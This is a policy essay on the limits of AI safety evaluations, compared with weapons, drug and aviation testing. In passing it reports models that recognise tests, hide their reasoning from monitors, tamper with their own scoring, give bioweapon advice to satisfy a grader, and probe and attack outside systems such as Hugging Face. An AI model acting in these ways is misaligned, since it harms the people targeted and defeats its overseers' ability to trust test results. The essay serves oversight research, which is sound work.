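Models' ability to recognize tests complicated the follow-up work on Mythos 5. The model was the most aggressive that either Anthropic or the UK institute tested, and newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organizations disagree about whether this is because training has improved or because the newer models could tell they were being evaluated.

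A company could release the newer models with more confidence if the first explanation is right, but the good results are worth little if the second is. Two expert organizations with access to the transcripts could not agree on which it was, and this seems to reflect a shortfall of technique. In its August report, Anthropic lists as a limitation the possibility that models recognize tests more often than it believes.

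Anthropic reruns a model many times with small changes to the environment and inspects the model's internal state for signs of what the model has inferred. It had been using both methods to investigate whether the models in the July incidents knew the internet was real, but at the end of August it still had no full answer.

An experiment by Anthropic shows what a better test might look like. Anthropic deliberately trained a model in 80 flawed environments that let it earn rewards by cheating, then tested it in simulations based partly on the year's incidents. This model attacked simulated systems, tampered with its own scoring and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making biological weapons. Anthropic's released models did nothing as bad in the same simulations. The tests can therefore distinguish a very bad model from an ordinary one, which few published evaluations have been shown to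 do. A model with a subtler fault, or one better at recognizing simulations, might still pass.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) is more skeptical. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra thinks there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and worries that people are discussing how to "verify" and "audit" companies before anyone has agreed on what to measure. On this view, hiring many more auditors would mostly produce more opinions. That is too pessimistic about the faults of 2026, many of which a competent auditor with a checklist would have caught, but it is fair about Cotra's main worry, the risk of AI systems undermining human control.

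### Reasoning that no longer shows

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators read it to learn why a model did something. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) reports that this evidence is weakening as models increasingly solve hard problems without writing down the steps. The institute also found that newer models are generally better at avoiding oversight when testers tell them to.

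*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind the announcement, draws on the institute's pre-deployment tests since May. Some of the changes came faster than the researchers had expected. Other ways of monitoring a model, such as recording its actions or examining its internal state, can't yet fully replace reading its written reasoning. If a model stops writing down its steps, an evaluator can't read them however large the budget, so this is mainly a shortfall of technique.

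Developers may cause part of this loss themselves. If they reward or punish a model for what it writes while reasoning, the model can learn to hide what it is really doing, so Anthropic tries to keep the reasoning out of its training signals. In the spring of 2026, the company discovered that several software misconfigurations had accidentally included the reasoning in those signals during some training runs. It was also creating training environments faster than it could vet them. It froze changes for about a month, flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for problems such as broken tasks, and fixed those before using them again. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated checks as false alarms. All these shortfalls in capacity worsened the technical problem of telling from a model's reasoning what it is really doing.

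### Benchmarks that run out

A benchmark stops being useful when the best models score close to the maximum, because it can't distinguish them from more capable models. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often reach this point within two years of release. Test questions also leak into training data, which inflates the scores.

METR had only a limited time in March 2026 to examine an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and it had too few tasks long enough to challenge the model. Its best-known measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, with length measured by the hours a skilled human would need. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. The interval is so wide because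 of the shortage of long tasks. A range from about one working day to more than a working week is little help in deciding whether a model could run a research project alone.

By August Anthropic had the same problem. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, so it still rated that risk as low, but less confidently. This may help explain why METR thought the July models could already have passed the early-warning level. Once a test has saturated, the only safe assumption is that a model might have passed that level.

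Evaluators can write harder tests. METR and the research group Epoch AI built one in which a model has to recreate a complex program without seeing its source code, and current agents complete some tasks that would take people weeks. The shortfall is therefore mostly in the capacity to produce such tests, and filling it is expensive and has to be done repeatedly. A task that takes an expert three weeks also takes weeks to design and check, and the next generation of models may solve it within months. Sarma and colleagues recommend steady public and philanthropic funding for groups outside the AI companies to keep producing new tests, including some that stay secret.

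In the August report, Anthropic disclosed that one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse had a gap for eleven months before anyone noticed, and it revised an earlier risk rating as a result. Checking that a filter works requires no new science, so this was also a capacity shortfall.

### Who can evaluate independently

An evaluator needs more than access to be independent. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, November 2026) sets three conditions. Evaluators must be able to use their own judgment and publish without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their resources. They must be able to run the tests and repeat them. Their institution must also last long enough to assess models over time.

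The paper separates authority over a test's design from authority over its infrastructure, meaning the computing power, data, money and model access the test depends on. It applies this distinction to twelve evaluation projects in Africa and to three joint tests by a network of ten government AI institutes. In the joint tests, the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute, the only African member, wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that it ran a model itself. Across all the cases, no evaluator that designed a test without controlling the infrastructure achieved more than partial independence.

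Adan and colleagues' third condition is a reason against funding evaluations one project at a time. They treat a grant as money the evaluator controls while it lasts, because the donor can't withdraw it at will. A group with a one-year grant can test this year's model and publish what it likes, but it may have no staff left to repeat the tests when the developer updates the model. Credits from a technology company are worse, since the company can also stop renewing them if it dislikes the findings.

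The evidence is limited because it covers only the twelve projects with enough public documentation to study, and the lack of a record of Kenya running a model doesn't prove that it couldn't have. Adan and colleagues also insist that the problem is one of control as well as capacity. The definitions used for weapons testing include authority and access in capacity, so under them a lack of control is also a lack of capacity. The distinction still matters to anyone trying to fix the problem, because donating more computing time would leave the donor in control.

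METR meets the paper's first condition better than the third. It designs its own assessments and can publish its disagreements, but its most valuable resource, access to Anthropic's models and records, comes through a contract.

### General-purpose models in the Pentagon

The Pentagon buys language models from the same companies but is poorly equipped to test them itself. Its 2024 manual has no test procedure for generative AI, its basic courses for testers don't appear to cover AI, and the 2025 cuts abolished the DOT&E directorate responsible for emerging technologies.

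The procedure is missing at least partly because testers lack the technique, while the other two gaps come from a lack of institutional capacity. In the meantime, military testers could use the results that companies and government institutes produce before release. Those results cover only the model, so they can't show whether a tired officer would notice a mistake in the model's summary of an intelligence report, which is the kind of question operational testing is meant to answer.

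### What the law requires

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to evaluate the most capable general-purpose models, those that pose "systemic risk", using standard methods that reflect the state of the art. Companies must carry out and document adversarial testing, reduce the risks they find, and report serious incidents to the authorities. The requirement to use state-of-the-art methods can correct a lack of capacity but does little about a lack of technique, because companies can use only the methods that exist.

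California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is mainly about disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks and say how much outside evaluators were involved, but the law does not require them to use any. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger version than the one California passed.

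Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic signed in 2026, some companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. A company's own safety policy can also commit it to act on a bad evaluation result, but the company can rewrite the policy. Calvin complained that the third version of Anthropic's policy drops the company's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it can't show that the risks are under control. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

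The state rules may not last. A leaked draft federal bill, which Anthropic had shared with Congress, would override significant parts of state AI law. Calvin thinks the replacement federal rules would make it very hard for the government to block a model's release.

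## What weapons testing implies for relying on AI evaluations

An AI evaluator can often repeat a test overnight, which almost no weapons tester can do, and this makes capacity shortfalls easier to repair. But AI evaluators have far weaker legal rights than DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, so shortfalls are more likely because evaluators can't insist on the time, access or follow-up that a good test needs.

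### Cheap trials and large budgets

The UK AI Security Institute recorded 122 runs of its cyber tests in four days in July 2026, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. The F-35 program spent years building a simulator before it could run 64 trials. AI evaluators need no airspace, target drones or working aircraft. Copies of a model are identical, so evaluators can run thousands at once, and they can test exactly the version users will get. By contrast, in 2022 the Navy had flight data for its MQ-25 refueling drone only from a prototype of a different design.

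AI evaluators can also quickly replace a test that is no longer useful. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that a model called Astra scored 100 percent on a benchmark that tests whether models can write attacks on known software flaws. OpenAI was concerned that the test had leaked into the training data, so it built a new version from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. The Navy, by contrast, spent ten years studying how to replace its aging test ship and still does not have a new one.

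Money is also less scarce, judging by what Anthropic and Accenture plan to spend. But the F-35 program missed six of its nine planned cyber tests in fiscal 2025 despite its large budget.

The most useful AI tests may also be expensive. In July 2026 the UK institute warned that estimates of a model's cyber abilities depend on how much computing power the testers use, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A model that fails at an attack with little computing power may succeed with more, so a test that uses too little can make a dangerous model look safe.

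### Short deadlines and borrowed access

Soldiers tested IBCS, the Army's air defense network, for ten months. Outside evaluators of AI models rarely get access more than a few weeks before launch, and the developer decides whether they get any, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). With three weeks or less, they can find obvious weaknesses but usually can't design new testing methods or rerun tests that failed, as *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains. More time would give more reliable results but might delay release.

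Governments work under similar pressure. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order inviting developers to give federal testers access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). PBS reported that some in the industry had expected a longer review, and that Trump had declined to sign an earlier version, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

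A Senate bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency access at least 21 days before release. But according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, the bill would not require government approval or make developers fix anything. Britain's testing is also voluntary, though its AI minister has not ruled out a law.

Access is often too narrow as well as too short. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that most outside evaluators have not seen developers' live internal systems, so they have struggled to judge whether the safeguards there are good enough.

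Frequent updates make a short deadline worse. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a finding apply only to the version and uses tested. Under that rule, if a company updates a model every month and an evaluator needs two months to test it, the findings could always apply to an outdated version.

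| | US weapons | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Access to records | DOT&E has a legal right | Developer decides in the US and Britain; the EU can demand access to a model |
| Approval of test plans | DOT&E, for most major programs | No outside body |
| Power over release | DOT&E must report before full production but has no veto | None in the US or Britain; the EU can restrict or withdraw a model |
| Usual time for outside tests | Months | Days or weeks |
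| Cost of one more trial | Often high | Usually low |

The European Union is the main exception. Its AI Office can demand access to a model, fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, and request that the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to the European Commission. The office intends to try talks first. If a company offers commitments during them, the Commission can make those commitments binding and close the matter, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains.

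On paper, the AI Office can take a product away from its users, which DOT&E can't. But models don't need the office's approval before release, and its authority is of limited use without expertise. Adan and colleagues classify the office's role in international joint tests as running tests that others had designed.

American AI evaluators are in the weakest position. The Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E) lost most of its posts in 2025, but Defense Secretary Hegseth could not abolish it or end its right to see test data unless Congress passed a new law. No law similarly protects METR's access to Anthropic's records.

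### Four links multiplied

Testing prevents harm only if four links hold, so the probability that it catches a given fault is the product of their probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier links held:

P(caught) = P(funded) × P(carried out, if funded) × P(detects, if carried out) × P(acted on, if detected)

Suppose these are 0.9, 1/3, 0.6 and 0.8. The values are illustrative, though the F-35 program did complete one in three of its planned cyber tests. The product of the four values is 0.144, so testing catches the fault about 14 percent of the time, even though three of the four steps usually succeed.

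| Case | Carried out | Detects | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1/3 | 0.6 | 14% |
| Better methods | 1/3 | 0.9 | 22% |
| More tests completed | 0.9 | 0.6 | 39% |
| Fault that is hard to detect | 1/3 | 0.1 | 2% |
| The same fault, better methods | 1/3 | 0.9 | 22% |
| The same fault, more tests completed | 0.9 | 0.1 | 6% |

At the starting values, an organization gains more by completing its tests than by improving its methods. Raising the chance that the tests are completed from 1/3 to 0.9 multiplies the overall chance of finding a fault by 2.7, while raising the chance that completed tests detect it from 0.6 to 0.9 multiplies the overall chance by only 1.5. Improving methods helps more if the chance of detection starts below 1/3. If it starts at 1/10, for example, raising it to 0.9 multiplies the overall chance by 9.

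The first result depends on the assumption that organizations carry out only a third of funded tests. DOT&E has rated testing adequate in about two-thirds of its evaluations. If two-thirds is also the chance that an organization carries out a funded test properly, better methods raise the catch rate from 29 to 43 percent, while completing more tests raises it only to 39 percent. The calculation can't establish that capacity generally matters more than technique, but it does show which facts about a program determine which one matters more.

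The reversal for hard faults also assumes that research will produce sufficiently better methods. If a year of research raises detection only from 0.1 to 0.2, the catch rate rises to 5 percent, still less than the organization would achieve by completing its existing tests. Research is the better choice only if it raises detection above 0.27. Nobody can guarantee that for a hidden trigger in a model, which the National Academies committee said the best available tests might miss.

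Different faults in one model can call for different investments. A gap in a misuse filter is easy to detect if someone tests for it, so the developer should make sure that testing happens. A tendency to behave well only under observation may go undetected in every planned test, in which case completing the tests would mostly produce false confidence.

### When the links move together

The formula is exact if each probability is right for the fault and the organization in question, but it can mislead if someone uses industry averages. For example, if every link has a probability of 0.9 at a careful company and 0.3 at a careless one, the average for each link is 0.6, and multiplying the four averages gives 13 percent. The true average is 33 percent, because the careful company catches 66 percent of its faults and the careless one catches under 1 percent. The careless company needs almost all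 the help, which the averages don't show.

The links are probably correlated. A manager who fears bad news may underfund a test, cut it short and then dispute the result, as Senator Roth's account of weapons projects suggests.

Spending on one link can also strengthen another. An evaluator with eight weeks instead of three is more likely to finish the test and has time to adapt a method to the model, which improves detection. A clear result is also harder to dismiss than a vague one.

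Giving evaluators power over release could make their tests less informative, even though someone would be more likely to act on the results. If a bad result can stop a launch worth billions of dollars, the developer has more reason to keep the test narrow or the evaluator poorly informed. This is a reason to give evaluators rights of access along with any power over release.

The last link failed at least partly at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. In July, models the company was testing planned and carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, another AI company. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that during one training run, agents had increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when their tools didn't work. In some cases the training had rewarded them for it. OpenAI had some of the evidence it needed but didn't do enough to prevent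 the attack.

A second evaluator helps less than it would if the two evaluators' results were independent. If each had an independent 14 percent chance of catching a fault, at least one would catch it about 26 percent of the time. But evaluators often depend on the same developer for access and use similar benchmarks, so they tend to miss the same faults.

### Who pays and who chooses

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to grade their securities. A bank that did not get the top grade from one agency could go to another, and the agencies gave top grades to securities backed by risky mortgages. Kalkar and colleagues see the same weakness in AI evaluation, because developers usually choose and pay their own evaluators.

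A voluntary accord of September 2026 keeps that arrangement. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the auditors' reports. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that six companies have since agreed to hire an auditor by December 31, 2026, but have set no date for the auditors to finish. The pledge makes funding for an audit more likely, but does little to ensure that the auditor completes it or that the company acts on it.

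State laws go a little further. Illinois will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. In September 2026, California passed a law to certify evaluators, but it doesn't require developers to use them.

Since 1992 American drug companies have paid fees that fund the Food and Drug Administration's review of their products, but they can't choose a different reviewer. The agency used the fees to hire staff, and review times roughly halved over the following decade. In return, the agency accepted deadlines, which it renegotiates with the industry every five years. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before their deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later. The agency disputed their data. If the finding is right, industry money solved the staffing problem but created pressure to finish on time.

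Kalkar and colleagues want AI companies to pay compulsory fees into a pooled fund. Its administrator would choose the evaluators and pay them for completed work, whatever they found. A protected reserve would pay for repeat tests, which companies could not veto. This design addresses the flaw in credit ratings, but the drug deadlines suggest that lawmakers should also prevent companies from bargaining over how much time evaluators get.

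### When the manufacturer checks its own work

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf, because it has too few specialists to do everything itself and the makers' engineers know the aircraft best. Any agency that might regulate AI companies would also have too few specialists, and the companies' engineers would know their systems best.

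The Boeing 737 MAX shows how delegation can fail. Its flight-control software could push the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor, and it did so before two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. A House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the software and considered the outcome catastrophic. Some Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew about this session but did not tell the agency.

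Under the sorting rule, this was "known and ignored". Boeing had a suitable method, used it and found the hazard, but the result did not reach the people who could withhold approval. More simulator time would not have helped unless someone had reported the results to them.

The FAA's overall record is still very good. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving AI models before release, notes that American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024, with over ten million flights a year. That figure makes the FAA's record look somewhat better than it is, because it excludes both 737 MAX crashes, which involved foreign airlines. The low death count also reflects decades of accident investigations, and AI has no such history.

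AI developers do even more of their own checking than Boeing did, and no US agency oversees it. Delegation would be safer if testers had to report dangerous results directly to someone outside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* cites nuclear power and banking as precedents for placing outside assessors inside a firm. Nuclear inspectors work for the regulator, so they are harder to remove than METR's team at Anthropic.

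### Protected budgets and compulsory publication

The reported plan for another cut to DOT&E's budget suggests that how well a law protects a tester's budget depends on its wording. A minimum number of staff or a fixed share of program spending would be harder to evade than a duty to request enough money.

A company can protect an overseer's budget by handing over the money in advance. Meta did this for its Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews the company's decisions on users' posts. Kalkar and colleagues report that the board's trust started with $130 million for six years. Meta can't take that money back, but the board still depends on Meta for later contributions. An AI evaluator with a similar trust could publish several years of unfavorable results before it had to worry about renewal.

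Publication costs much less than testing and lets outsiders check whether testing took place. DOT&E's reports showed how few F-35 cyber tests had taken place and how often the fighter's software fell behind schedule. But the Pentagon removed those reports from its public website, which suggests that a legal duty to publish needs someone to enforce it.

American AI testing has been less open from the start. The government's earlier agreements to test models from Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* asked Trump to publish the voluntary framework for reviewing models, which was still confidential.

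A draft federal bill would require developers to publish a report on each new model by the time they release it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The report would cover risk assessments and the role of outside parties. It would be more useful if it also had to give the number of trials and failures in each test. It should also list the tests that the developer planned but did not complete, because otherwise a developer can skip a test without anyone noticing.

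### No release before the tests are finished

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid form of a common strep drug after checking its flavor, appearance and smell. Nobody had tested whether it was poisonous. The liquid contained a chemical used in antifreeze, and it killed more than 100 people. *Certified Safe* uses this case to explain why Congress began requiring drug makers in 1938 to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

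The missing toxicity test was a failure of capacity, since a laboratory ran one as soon as doctors reported deaths. A rule against selling untested drugs works well against that kind of failure, because a company that skips the test can't sell the drug. The first version of the rule was weak because it gave the government only 60 days to reject a drug. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress extended this to 180 days and began requiring trials to test whether drugs worked.

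The equivalent rule for weapons applies only to full-rate production, and the Pentagon had received over 900 F-35s before the program reached that stage. An AI law that exempted "limited" or "preview" releases could similarly let a company reach millions of users before anyone finished the tests.

A strict law can't make a poor test better. Even if the law guaranteed that developers funded every test, completed it and acted on the result, the chance of catching a fault would equal the chance that the test detects it, which is 60 percent for the ordinary fault in the earlier example and 10 percent for the hard one. *Certified Safe* acknowledges this problem. Its main obstacles include the need for complete requirements and for reliable experiments to show that a model meets them.

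Without such a law, a company can still set the rule for itself. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release after concluding that the model might reach the company's "critical" level of cyber ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that this may have been the first time a leading AI company committed to slowing work on one of its models because of cyber risk. A voluntary rule can work, but a company can also drop it, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its commitment to pause training.

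### What a limited release can teach

Some faults appear only in use, so a developer might learn more by releasing a model to a few customers and watching closely than by testing it for another six months. Suppose a model does something harmful once in 100,000 uses. There would be about a 10 percent chance of seeing this at least once in 10,000 trials before release. If 10,000 customers each used the model ten times a day, the fault would appear about once a day, and a week of use would almost certainly reveal it.

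Real customers also bring requests and software that no evaluator thought of. This is a large advantage over benchmarks.

Developers already release models this way. Anthropic first gave Mythos to a small group of trusted partners, then added 150 organizations in June 2026, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI planned to limit Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a few testers, including the US government and organizations that protect critical infrastructure. It also added monitors that read the model's reasoning and can stop any action that looks unauthorized.

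A limited release is better than more testing only if someone notices the failures. In the example, if monitors caught only one failure in ten, a week of use would give about even odds of finding the fault. The harm from each failure must also be small or reversible, and the developer must be able to withdraw the model quickly. The early users should resemble the later ones. Astra's first testers could show whether it refused too many legitimate requests, but they were professional network defenders, so their use would reveal little about what criminals would do with it.

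The customer also needs staff who can act on the results. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) describes two AI tools in a national school system, one that screens children's growth from photographs and one that listens to them read. Both worked well enough technically but stalled before wider use, partly because the system still needed ways to refer children to qualified people. A pilot without those people would have produced warnings but little help, and it probably would have revealed little about which warnings were right.

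### When harm comes faster than the monitoring

*OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not find out about the attack on Hugging Face until a week after it happened. A week's delay would allow about seven failures in the example of 10,000 customers, and about 70,000 with 100 million customers. That may be acceptable if each failure is a wrong answer about a train time, but not if it is a break-in at a hospital.

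The attack also happened during testing, before any customer had the model. Limiting a model's release can't protect against harm it does inside the company or after escaping from an evaluation. The developer has to secure the test environment and monitor the model as soon as it can do serious harm. After the attack, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks to improve isolation and monitoring.

It also turned the incident into a test by simulating the conditions before the attack with the usual safeguards off. An older model tried to break into off-limits systems in 56 percent of runs, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but Astra might have behaved well because it recognized the simulation. The older model's failures at least show that the test can detect the fault.

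Some harm is permanent even if the developer notices it within minutes. A user who has obtained working instructions for a biological weapon keeps them after the company closes the account. When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, remove the safeguards and run the model privately. The company can't monitor every use or withdraw the model, so any fault that testing misses before release is permanent.
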